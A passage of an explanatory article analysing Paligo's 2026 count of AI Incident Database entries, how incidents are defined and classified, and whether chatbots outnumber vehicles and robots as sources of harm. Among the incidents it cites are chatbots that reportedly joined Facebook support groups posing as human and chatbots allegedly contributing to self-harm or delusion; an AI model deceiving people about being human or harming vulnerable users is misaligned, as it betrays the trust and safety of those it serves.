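# The 2026 analysis of 1,406 AI incidents: are chatbots the main source of harm?

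## What did the analysis find, and what is an AI incident?

Paligo's *The Anatomy of Harmful AI* analyzes 1,406 entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or came close to causing it. Paligo, a Swedish company that sells software for managing technical documentation, published the analysis in spring 2026. It found that 49% of the entries involved software with no physical machine, while 15% involved vehicles and mobile robots. The press then reported this as a finding about particular products, and a claim began to circulate that chatbots, recommendation systems and automated posting tools cause more harm than robots or self-driving cars.

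According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing industry news site, Paligo posted its page on 30 March 2026 and sent the findings to the press on 23 April. PPC Land's article, published that same day, is the fullest account of the figures apart from Paligo's own. It includes decimals and several categories missing from Paligo's text.

The author named on the page, Jonathan Björkman, is a digital PR and content specialist who works with Paligo on search optimisation and "earned media", meaning press coverage that a company doesn't pay for. According to the note on method, unnamed researchers at Paligo did the sorting, and PPC Land describes Björkman as their leader. After the results, the page gives five pieces of advice on preparing documents for AI systems, which together come close to describing what Paligo sells. It advises companies to give their content a consistent structure, keep one authoritative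 version of each passage, label everything with metadata, check AI output against the source and retire old material.

Little of this advice follows from the results. Paligo's examples include a deepfake investment scam, a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match and a fatal crash on Tesla's Autopilot, none of which better document management would have prevented. The commercial motive helps to explain the emphasis, but it does not make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can recount the incidents in the public database. Directly under the 49% figure, Paligo warns companies that manage technical documentation about their "operational risks", citing a $439,000 report with fabricated academic citations that the consultancy Deloitte submitted to the Australian government.

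### How an event enters the database

A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. The database lists only these two as current incident editors.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* attributes part of that improvement to the industry's study of past accidents in a shared archive. Aviation databases draw on flight logs and expert investigations, but the AIID's editors have no comparable sources. They rely mainly on public information such as news stories, legal allegations and company disclosures, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and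 colleagues, 2025). They often do not know which version of a model was involved or how many people it affected.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. This version of the guide dates from 1 October 2026, about six months after Paligo took its data, but Paeth and colleagues gave the definition in the same words in 2025, so it covers the entries that Paligo counted.

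To apply the definition, an editor works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can one identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did that system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there real harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

The requirement of an event excludes much material about AI risk. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after the public launch, submissions describing a danger but no event had piled up in the review queue. Editors now file such material separately, as "issues". For example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to attack is an issue, while an attack that damages a real target is an incident.

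An event can count as an AI incident even if the AI system was not the only or main cause of the harm. The editor excludes an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, as when a company's AI programme leaks staff data through an ordinary lapse in access controls. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction, so a deepfake scam qualifies even though the software that made the video worked as its makers intended.

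Harm must be more than ordinary inconvenience, but it can be modest. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may be enough. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people is normally not an incident. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, the event can qualify. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because the robot's own safeguard worked.

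These rules affect any comparison between chatbots and cars. Atherton and McGregor ordinarily count a collision involving an automated driving system as an incident. A false or offensive chatbot answer is not enough, and editors also look for someone who relied on it or some other concrete consequence. Many chatbot errors therefore never enter the archive, and those that do have met a requirement that a car crash meets almost automatically, because the crash is itself a concrete consequence.

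### Reports, incident IDs and cautious titles

Anyone can submit an event to the AIID, which encourages people to do so when they are in doubt. They submit a *report*, which is a source document, usually a news article, with its address, title, author, dates and text. An editor then searches the archive for the same event and, if it is already there, attaches the report to the existing entry. If the event is new and passes the test, the editor creates an *incident ID*, a numbered record with a short title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The record also lists the systems involved, their developers and deployers, and the parties they harmed or nearly harmed.

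"Deployer" here means the person or organisation that put the system to use, such as the scammer in a deepfake scam. The company whose model produced the fake video would be listed as the developer, but only if a source identifies it.

Reports far outnumber incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how companies and others respond to AI harm, used 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports, about five per incident. When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice joins the original entry instead of starting a new one. Paligo counted incidents, so a crash that made headlines for weeks has the same weight in its figures as a scam that one local newspaper covered.

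One incident ID can still cover very different amounts of harm. Incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Incident 711 is a US regulator's new investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to count, because editors have to decide whether a stream of fake posts is one operation or several events. Atherton and McGregor allow a record for the campaign and a separate record for a part that has its own date, victim or consequences, but they advise against a new record for every post or image.

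Editors also decide where to look. The database's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, and the next named contributor has 93. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton describes the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, numbered 1362 to 1470. Paligo's total of 1,406 fits the numbering in the middle of that period. Atherton was then running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe, which brought in a run of deepfake health scams from Croatia and Bulgaria, some of them two years old. A search in another region, or for another kind of event, would have produced a somewhat different mix. Atherton calls the archive a fraction of what happens, most of which goes unreported. The archive had grown further by late September 2026, when the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident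 Database* page showed an entry numbered 1697.

Many titles contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" because the editors do not investigate events themselves and treat the database as a record of publicly documented allegations. Under the guide, the wording depends on the evidence. Titles use "allegedly" for claims in pending lawsuits and for wrongdoing that a company has settled without admitting. They can state as fact an event that the company admits or a violation that a court or regulator has formally found. If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the title attributes that judgement to someone.

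Others who use the entries tend to drop the caution. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 700* is titled "Meta's AI Chatbots Are Reportedly Entering Online Support Communities Uninvited". Paligo cites what is evidently the same case, chatbots that joined grief and mental health groups on Facebook and answered as though human, but leaves out the "reportedly", as does PPC Land. The story may well be accurate, but the 1,406 entries mix court findings, admissions and untested claims, and a percentage doesn't show how many there are of each.

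### The results

Paligo sorted the entries in six ways. It used the database's existing classifications and, where an entry had none, searched its record for keywords. The table combines Paligo's figures with the more detailed ones from PPC Land.

| Grouping | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Software-only 49%; vehicles and mobile robots 15.1%; consumer devices 9.3%; weapons 1.9% |
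| Sector | Information and communications 25%; transportation and storage 13%; arts, entertainment and recreation 11%; public administration and defence 11% |
| Type of harm | Physical safety 20%; financial loss 16%; psychological harm 14%; civil liberties violations 13% |
| Deployer | Unidentified scammers and fraudsters 15.1%; OpenAI 4.6%; Google 4.2%; Facebook 3.8%; Tesla 3.1%; Meta 2.9%; Microsoft 2.1%; Amazon 1.9%; TikTok 1.8% |
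| Affected group | General public 26%; democracy and elections 18.1%; social media users 12.7%; politicians and public figures 5%; students 4.9%; women, minors and workers 3.3% to 3.6% each; journalists and researchers 1.7%; elderly people 1.4% |
| Named platform | Social media platforms together 19% (of incidents that implicate a system); ChatGPT 4.3%; Facebook 4%; TikTok 1.4% |

If the percentages refer to all 1,406 entries, about 690 are in the software-only group and about 210 in the vehicle group. The four published shares for system type add up to only 75%. Paligo also had categories for CCTV cameras and medical systems. Neither page gives their size, but they must be small, because Paligo puts software at almost twice all physical systems combined. So more than a fifth of the entries seem to be counted as neither software nor physical systems. The software share would be well above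 half if most of these were really software, and the gap would shrink considerably if most involved machines.

Physical safety is the most common type of harm, even though software is the most common type of system. PPC Land attributes this to software failures that lead to danger in the real world, such as bad medical guidance. That surely explains some cases, but a simpler explanation is that vehicles and mobile robots cause most of the physical harm. They make up 15.1% of incidents, and Paligo calls them the category most associated with injury and death, so they could account for most of the 20% of incidents classed as physical safety. Paligo did not publish a breakdown of harm by system type, which would settle the question.

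The largest group of deployers by a wide margin is unidentified scammers, mostly in cases of voice cloning and investment fraud, although the press attention went to OpenAI, Google and Facebook. Part of the scammers' lead comes from the labelling, since they all share one tag while companies are listed separately. Labelling also affects the order of the companies, because Facebook and Meta have separate entries even though Meta owns Facebook. Together they could reach 6.7%, which would put Meta ahead of OpenAI, unless many incidents carry both names.

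AIID editors record harm to institutions and public processes as well as to people, so the list of affected groups includes "democracy and elections", which ranks second. Paligo also reports that where harm fell on one group more than others, race or ethnicity was the most common distinguishing factor, at 16% of all incidents. This must be a separate count, because Black people and minority groups rank below students in the list of affected groups. One of Paligo's examples is an algorithm for testing kidney function that underestimated the health risk of Black patients.

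Paligo's sector figures are slightly inconsistent. Paligo gives information and communications 25% of incidents in its summary, but later writes that one in five fell within IT. The second figure may refer to a narrower category, but the page does not define one.

Paligo rightly adds several caveats. The percentages are shares of incidents in which a category came up, not shares of total harm. A fatal crash and a chatbot misquoting an airline's fare rules each count as one incident. The figures also don't establish legal liability. Companies are listed because incident reports mentioned them, and Paligo thinks their ranking largely reflects how widely people use their systems. Some categories overlap, so one incident can count more than once. For example, the chatbots in the Facebook support groups belong under Facebook as a platform, under social media as a class, and under chatbots for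 anyone counting those.

Paligo calls every entry "harmful" without noting that the AIID also accepts near misses and unproven allegations. In an early classification of 100 entries on the AI Incident Database site, analysts found that harm had occurred in 41 cases and nearly occurred in 15, and they could not tell in the other 44. Those 100 entries are too few and too old to represent the whole archive in 2026, but they make it unlikely that all 1,406 incidents caused harm.

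### From software to chatbots

For system type, Paligo's page uses the term "software-only systems", which PPC Land explains as covering platforms, algorithms and language models that act without any physical object in between. This broad category includes chatbots and deepfake scams, but also court risk scores, hiring filters and trading algorithms. Paligo does not break it down.

The wording of the result changed as others repeated it. Independent coverage from May 2026, when the claim about chatbots was circulating, is hard to find. In the coverage that can be traced, PPC Land published an article and then posted about it on the social network Mastodon. That post was the only source for PulseAugur's *AI harm stems from software, not robots, study finds*, an undated summary written by one of Google's Gemini models.

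| Text | How it puts the finding |
|---|---|
| Paligo, 30 March 2026 | 49% of documented incidents involve "software-only systems" |
| PPC Land, article of 23 April 2026 | The most common source of AI harm is software: "chatbots, recommendation engines, automated publishing tools, and deepfake platforms" |
| PPC Land on Mastodon, as PulseAugur reproduces it | "Most AI harm comes from software, not robots"; chatbots, recommendation engines and deepfakes "dominate the incident record" |
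| PulseAugur, undated | Chatbots, recommendation engines and deepfake technology are "the most frequent culprits" |

The decisive change came first, when PPC Land replaced Paligo's category with a list of four products. Further down, it calls recommendation engines one of the "four primary software-only system types cited", but Paligo's page has no such list. The list may come from the press release of 23 April, or it may be the journalist's summary of Paligo's examples, which include chatbots, recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The closest match for automated publishing tools is a remark in Paligo's key findings about AI errors "in publishing and documentation", which is Paligo's own line of business. The list isn't misleading if read as a set of examples, but by the time of the Mastodon post it had become a ranking that put three products at the top of the record and left out publishing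 tools.

The word "harm" also replaced "incidents." Paligo's caveat rules out that substitution, although Paligo's own title and headings encourage it. PPC Land repeats the caveat near the end of its article, after telling readers that the harm "most likely to materialize" is a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a recommendation system spreading harmful content. A tally of recorded events can't support that claim about probability without data on how often people use each kind of system. "Most" is wrong even for the count itself, since 49% is just under half, unless one excludes the entries that have no published system type.

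Paligo published no total for chatbots. The only chatbot with its own figure on Paligo's page is ChatGPT, which appears in 4.3% of incidents, or about 60 entries. Vehicles and mobile robots, which chatbots supposedly outrank, appear in more than three times as many incidents as ChatGPT.

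## How were the 1,406 incidents sorted?

Paligo does not say which of the AIID's classification schemes its researchers used or how many incidents were already classified. Its category names suggest they used CSETv0, an early scheme that covers about 100 incidents. A later scheme covers at most 300 more. The researchers must therefore have sorted at least 1,000 of the 1,406 incidents by keyword search, and Paligo has not published the keywords.

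### Where the categories came from

Paligo's figures for companies, affected groups and platforms probably come from fields that the AIID's editors fill in. These fields have gaps, especially in older records. Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to add missing system tags when they open an old record for another reason.

The labels for sector, type of harm and type of system come from taxonomies, classification schemes that researchers apply to existing entries. The AIID hosts several, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Some classify technical causes or areas of risk, and would not have helped separate software from machines.

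The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, created two of the taxonomies. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, date the first edition, CSETv0, to 2021 and report that it covered 100 annotations. Annotators used its "Physical system" field to record whether an AI system was part of a particular kind of hardware. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 66 incidents as software only, 16 as vehicle or mobile robot, 7 as consumer device, 2 as unclear and 1 as medical system.

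Paligo's system types have almost the same names, and two of its other labels also fit CSETv0 better than its successor, CSETv1. Paligo treats public administration and defence as one sector, as CSETv0 does, while CSETv1 separates them. Paligo also reports psychological harm, a category in CSETv0 that Hoffmann and Frase left out of CSETv1 but mentioned as a possible addition to future editions.

CSETv1 has an equivalent of the "Physical system" field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists a question about whether the AI is embedded in a physical system, and a free-text field for the type of system. A chatbot opened in a phone's browser does not count as embedded, because the phone only provides access to it. Paligo's researchers could have read a "no" as "software-only", but they would have had to convert the free-text answers into classes such as "consumer device", which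 they do not mention doing.

Sources differ on how many incidents CSETv1 covers. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 in 2024. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives "more than 200". CSET says that nearly 300 were annotated between June 2022 and June 2024 and that the work has stopped. The table shows how many incidents have no CSET label under each count.

| Labels available to Paligo | Incidents with a label | Incidents without one |
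|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 only | about 100 | about 1,306 (93%) |
| CSETv0 and CSETv1, taking CSETv1 as 214 | up to 314 | at least 1,092 (78%) |
| CSETv0 and CSETv1, taking CSETv1 as 300 | up to 400 | at least 1,006 (72%) |

The last two rows assume that no incident is in both samples. Any overlap would leave still more to the keywords.

A 49% share of the archive implies roughly 690 software-only incidents, and CSETv0 accounts for only 66 of them. The dependence on keywords is even clearer for psychological harm, where Paligo's 14% would be about 197 incidents. CSETv0 supplies 18 of those and CSETv1 none, so keywords must have produced roughly nine in ten.

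### Paligo's shares and the old sample

Since CSETv0 covers about 100 incidents, its counts are close to percentages and easy to set beside Paligo's.

| Category | Paligo | CSETv0 count |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | | |
| Information and communications | 25% | 26 |
| Transportation and storage | 13% | 13 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 11% | 13 |
| Public administration and defence | 11% | 12 |
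| **Type of harm** | | |
| Physical safety | 20% | 17 |
| Financial loss | 16% | 12 |
| Psychological harm | 14% | 18 |
| Civil liberties | 13% | 16 |
| Social or political systems | not in the top four | 19 |
| **Type of system** | | |
| Software only | 49% | 66 |
| Vehicle or mobile robot | 15.1% | 16 |
| Consumer device | 9.3% | 7 |

The sector figures are strikingly alike, which suggests that Paligo relied heavily on the old sample, perhaps by calculating sector shares only among incidents that already had a sector label. But the archive's mix of sectors may have stayed much the same as it grew, in which case a competent keyword search would produce similar shares. Even a random sample of 100 would typically differ from each of these four shares by three or four percentage points. CSETv0 differs by two at most, which is closer than chance would usually produce but not close enough to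 settle the question.

The CSETv1 data are slight evidence against a stable mix of sectors. Of the 268 sector labels on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, 31% are for information and communications, 13% for arts and entertainment, and 10% for transportation. Public administration and defence together make up only 6%, though part of the drop comes from law enforcement having its own class. The comparison is weak because, as Hoffmann acknowledges, CSET did not choose these incidents at random.

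The other two groups in the table suggest that Paligo did more than copy the old sample. Its software share is 17 points lower than CSETv0's, and its types of harm rank in a different order. Harm to social or political systems, the most common type in CSETv0, is not in Paligo's top four, so if Paligo used this category at all, it covers at most 13% of incidents. Yet Paligo lists "democracy and elections" as an affected group in 18.1% of incidents. Either the researchers dropped the category or their keywords missed many of the cases.

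The most likely explanation is that the sector shares depend more on the old labels than the system types do. That would matter for the claim about chatbots, because CSET designed the scheme in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The most common application tags in the CSETv0 sample are decision support, autonomous driving and recommendation engines, and chatbots are not in the top five. Any figure based mainly on this sample describes incidents from an earlier period.

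### The missing quarter

In PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026), the three physical categories account for 26.3% of incidents. Those three and the software category leave 24.7% of incidents, or about 350, without a published type.

CCTV cameras and medical systems can account for only a little of this gap. If they added even four percentage points to the physical share, the software share would be 1.6 times as large, well below the "almost twice" that Paligo reports. At least 300 or so incidents therefore seem to have no system type. The number is higher if some incidents count under two types, as Paligo's note on overlapping categories allows.

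CSET's annotators, who read the reports, marked only two incidents as unclear. Paligo's remainder is much larger, most plausibly because its keyword search found no matching words in those reports. If so, most of the missing incidents probably involve software. A report of a crash almost always mentions a car, but a report about an unfair exam grade or a rejected job application may contain none of the words a researcher would list for software.

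If the missing quarter divided in the same proportions as the rest, software would have 65% of the archive, almost the same as in CSETv0. If all of it were software, the share would be 74%. Physical systems would outnumber software, by 51% to 49%, only if every missing incident involved a machine, which is hard to believe. Paligo's basic finding that software incidents outnumber those involving machines is therefore probably right, and 49% may well be too low for software's share.

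Separating machines from software also takes judgment. Paligo's examples of consumer devices include an Amazon Alexa speaker that suggested a dangerous electrical challenge to a ten-year-old girl. The speaker is hardware, but the danger came from a conversational assistant's answer, so a count of chatbot harm might include the case. The scheme also has several classes for machines but only one for all software, which makes "software-only" likely to rank first. Its 49% should therefore be compared with the physical total of at least 26.3%, not only with the 15.1% for vehicles.

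### Percentages of what?

For several of Paligo's percentages, it is unclear which incidents make up the total.

Social media platforms appear in 19% of incidents "where a system was implicated". If this means all 1,406 entries, the platforms appear in about 267. If it means only entries whose editors named a system, the number is smaller, and it could be half as large if half the entries have no such tag. Paligo gives ChatGPT's 4.3% in the same part of the page but describes it as a share of all incidents, so the two figures may not be comparable. The 19% also doesn't measure harm caused by the platforms' own AI, because under the current guide editors may tag a platform that only carried the harmful material, such as a social network on which a scammer posted a deepfake.

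The figure for race has a similar problem. Paligo introduces it with the words "among incidents where a particular group is more heavily impacted" but then gives it as 16% of all documented incidents, which would be about 225. CSETv0 lists 23 incidents in which race was a basis for unequal harm, and CSETv1 lists 43, so the two schemes account for at most 66. Either Paligo found the other 159 or more using keywords, or it divided by a number smaller than 1,406. Searching news reports for the word "race" would be unreliable, because it also appears in stories about elections and competition between AI companies.

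The sector shares may have the same defect if Paligo calculated them only among labelled incidents. Readers cannot confidently convert any of these percentages into incident counts.

### How keywords misfile incidents

Real titles from the database show how sorting can go wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Autonomous vehicle systems* page includes Incident 640, a crash involving a Waymo robotaxi, and Paeth and colleagues cite Incidents 145 and 348. Paligo's rules are unknown, so the table uses invented rules of the kind a researcher might try first.

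| Incident title | Keyword rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 640: "Waymo Software Flaw Reportedly Leads to Double Collision with Tow Truck" | "Software" means software-only | A self-driving car counts as software with no machine |
| 348: "YouTube Recommendation Reportedly Pushed Election Fraud Content to Skeptics Disproportionately" | "Fraud" means financial loss | A political harm counts as a financial one |
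| 145: "Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light" | "Car", "vehicle" or "robot" means vehicle | The incident gets no system type |

A careful researcher would notice such cases and adjust the rules, but each change can cause new errors. Adding "Tesla" to the vehicle list would catch Incident 145, but it could also catch a scam that used a deepfake of Elon Musk, if the record included his role as head of Tesla.

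Searching more text than the title has the same drawback. Paligo says it searched "incident records", which could mean titles and short descriptions or every news article attached to each incident. Most incidents have several articles, so searching them all is more likely to turn up the right word, but also a wrong one from a passing remark.

It is also hard to tell from keywords what kind of event a record describes. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 full matches for 2025. The researchers reviewed them and found that six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three were broader accounts covering many users. A keyword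 search for "chatbot" and "suicide" could have found all 12, but it would not have distinguished a death from a safety test.

These errors skew the results in different directions, and nobody outside Paligo can tell how far they cancel out. Paligo has not published its keyword list or a file showing which category it assigned to each incident, and it does not say how many incidents it sorted by keyword. Other researchers can recount the public database, but they cannot check which incidents Paligo counted in its 49%.

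### How far do careful readers agree?

Reading each record is slower than searching for words. At CSET, two annotators classified each incident independently, then colleagues reviewed the annotations and checked a random selection before publication. CSET also kept refining its definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the work. Intangible harms are especially difficult to classify because it is often impossible to know whether they happened or only could have happened.

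Readers can even disagree about whether an incident involves AI. Hoffmann and Frase discuss what appears to be the kidney-function algorithm from Paligo's examples, a decades-old formula with a multiplier for race. They conclude that it did harm but was not AI, because their definition excludes statistical and rule-based formulas. CSET's stricter definition of AI harm, which also requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, removes about a third of the 268 sector labels in CSETv1. Each sector's share changes much less, with information and communications going from 31% to 34% of the labels and transportation from 10% to 12%.

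Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured agreement directly. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents under five schemes, using only the reports in the database. They then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the agreed labels with the answers of eight language models.

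For the two schemes with ordered levels, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm, conventionally only "fair", and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, or "moderate". The researchers attribute the disagreement to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and the judgement the schemes require.

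Several of the models did at least as well as this on severity, cause and broad area of risk. They did worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' final labels less often than they would have by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five schemes. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

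The comparison somewhat favors the models. The researchers scored them against labels that the reviewers had already discussed and corrected, but scored the reviewers against each other's first attempts. They also tested Opus 4.6 on the same 10 incidents they had used to improve the instructions. With so few incidents, one changed label moves the rate of exact agreement by 10 percentage points in three of the schemes. The MIT team plans a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

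The pilot did not test keyword searches, and none of its schemes classified incidents by whether they involved software or a machine. That distinction is probably easier to make than a judgement of severity, as CSETv0's two unclear cases suggest. Paligo's shares for types of harm depend more on judgement and are likely to contain more errors than the split between software and machines.

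## Are chatbots the largest group?

Chatbots are probably not the largest group. Paligo published no total for them, and synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered with AI) ranks first in most counts that separate kinds of software. Whether chatbots outrank vehicles and robots depends on how broadly one defines a chatbot.

The 4.3% for ChatGPT covers a single product. The 19% for social media platforms is not a total for recommendation systems, because Paligo's examples include Facebook's chatbots as well as a TikTok recommendation algorithm. Seven French families allege in a lawsuit that the algorithm exposed minors to content promoting self-harm.

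### The editors' groups in 2026

The AIID's editors sort new entries by theme. Atherton grouped the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 in one roundup and the 148 added from May to July in the next. The table combines the two lists. It merges AI agents with cybersecurity, which only the first roundup separates, and combines the small groups for profiling and economic harm.

| Group | February–April | May–July | Total |
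|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 | 49 (19%) |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 | 41 (16%) |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 | 29 (11%) |
| Physical systems | 7 | 18 | 25 (10%) |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 (9%) |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 | 23 (9%) |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 23 (9%) |
| Chatbots and interpersonal harm | 9 | 11 | 20 (8%) |
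| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 7 | 8 | 15 (6%) |
| Profiling, pricing and employment | 3 | 5 | 8 (3%) |

Chatbots are the eighth largest of the ten groups. Scams are the largest in both periods, and impersonation for profit was also the largest theme among the 108 entries that Atherton reviewed for the three months before.

Physical systems lead chatbots 25 to 20, but the lead is fragile. Chatbots were ahead in the first batch and well behind in the second, for which the editors had collected a number of self-driving car incidents and older chatbot cases. Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often each harm occurs.

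The physical group also includes four incidents that don't involve vehicles or robots: a sepsis alert, two surgical navigation systems and Google's earthquake warnings for Android phones. That leaves at most 21 that do. The chatbot group includes a Texas teenager's suicide, allegedly caused by an AI-generated video, so at most 19 of its incidents involve a chatbot. On this count, chatbots are involved in about as many incidents as vehicles and robots.

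Neither roundup has a group for recommendation systems or automated posting tools. Some incidents of both kinds may be in other groups, because the editors sort mainly by the harm or its setting. For example, AkiraBot, a program that spammed website contact forms with text from OpenAI's models, is listed under cybersecurity. The older CSETv0 sample does label recommendation engines. They and autonomous driving each account for 9 of its roughly 100 incidents, so the sample doesn't support the claim that recommendation systems cause more incidents than self-driving cars, let alone more harm.

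### What counts as a chatbot?

Most of the 20 incidents in the editors' chatbot group involve a conversation that allegedly contributed to self-harm, delusion, violence or emotional dependence. The editors put an incident in which a lawyer asks ChatGPT for precedents and then files fictitious ones among errors in formal records, although it also involves a chatbot. Incident titles in the formal-records group include the names ChatGPT, Claude and CoCounsel, an assistant from the legal research service Westlaw.

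Adding all 29 errors in formal records to the chatbot group gives 49 incidents, as many as scams and almost twice as many as physical systems. This total is somewhat too high. One of the 29 involves a fabricated screenshot of text messages that reportedly put a Florida woman in jail, and another involves a system that skipped or misannounced graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony. In others, nobody has identified the tool. For example, South Africa's draft AI policy cited works that do not exist, and observers suspect that a language model invented them.

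A still broader definition would include every incident involving a product known as a chatbot, whatever the user did with it. At least 14 entries in other groups name ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Copilot or Claude. In one, West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot when deciding whether to ban visiting football fans. In another, users of the social network X reportedly used Grok to sexualize images of a woman who had been killed in Minneapolis.

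| What counts as a chatbot incident | Incidents out of 257 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through conversation (the editors' group) | 20 | Behind physical systems, at 25 |
| The same, plus errors in formal records | up to 49 | Ahead of physical systems, level with scams |
| The same, plus other entries that name a well-known chatbot | about 63 | Ahead of any other single group |

The last row compares a very broad definition of chatbots with narrow definitions of everything else, which makes chatbots look like the largest group. Synthetic media appears in three of the editors' groups (scams, political influence and sexual abuse), which together have 113 incidents. Not all of these involve synthetic media, but most appear to, and the privacy group would add more cases of cloned voices and stolen likenesses. Some incidents count as both chatbot and synthetic media incidents, because Grok and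 ChatGPT generate images as well as text. Even so, if synthetic media is a single category, chatbots do not come first under any of the three definitions.

The middle definition seems closest to ordinary usage, since asking a program for legal citations is also a conversation. By that definition, chatbots probably outnumbered vehicles and robots among the entries added between February and July 2026.

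### Other counts of the same database

MIT's AI Incident Tracker gives each AIID entry a "primary purpose", meaning what the AI system was mainly for. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, deepfake video generation is the most common purpose in the database. The repository also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images have become much more common since 2022 and now account for around half of reported incidents.

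MIT's pilot study of the tracker's accuracy did not cover the labels for purpose, and nobody has published an error rate for the figure of about half. The figure is unlikely to be far off, because recognizing that a story is about a deepfake is presumably easier than grading the severity of harm.

The tracker also sorts incidents into seven areas of risk. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical paper that uses the tracker's data, gives totals for 1,498 incidents. The largest area is malicious actors, with 567 incidents, or 38%. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents in this area were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

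Only 42 of the 1,498 incidents, or 3%, fall under human-computer interaction. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports for TIME that this category includes delusions linked to conversations with ChatGPT. The 42 incidents are not a total for chatbots, because a chatbot's false answer could fall under misinformation (196 incidents) or system failures (314 incidents). A robotaxi crash would probably also fall under system failures.

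Booth also reports that before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often, and that deepfake video has since accounted for more incidents than all three combined. Vehicles therefore make up a larger share of the whole database than of incidents from recent years.

TechRound, a British site that covers start-ups, reports that the cybersecurity news site Cybernews examined only the 346 entries from 2025 and found deepfakes in 179, or 52%. Fraud appeared in 132 entries, 107 of which also involved deepfakes. Another 37 concerned violent or unsafe content, which Cybernews considers the most severe category.

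Cybernews also found ChatGPT named in 35 entries, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. If no entry named more than one of them, the four products account for 68 incidents, or 20% of the year's total. Deepfakes would still be more than two and a half times as common.

Counting product names can overstate or understate the role of chatbots. A German court case about copyright counts towards ChatGPT's 35, although it has little to do with the dangers of talking to a chatbot. Most entries, however, name no product. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, and Atherton explains in the same piece that reports of a scam on Facebook tend to implicate Meta but leave out the tool that made the fake. Some scammers surely write their messages with chatbots, and a count of product names would miss those cases.

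Another count gives deepfakes a much smaller share. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found 190 deepfake incidents in the AIID up to mid-2025, or 17.2% of the total, and put them at almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023. The overall share is low mainly because it includes the years before deepfakes were common. The National also used a narrower definition. It counted content that puts one person's face or voice onto another, while Cybernews counted fake audio, video and images in general, so only Cybernews would count an invented photograph of a flood.

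### Generative AI alone

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) produced the result most favorable to chatbots. The team combined the AIID with a second public archive, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and picked out by hand the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded a random tenth of these together as training, then coded the rest independently and met to resolve every disagreement.

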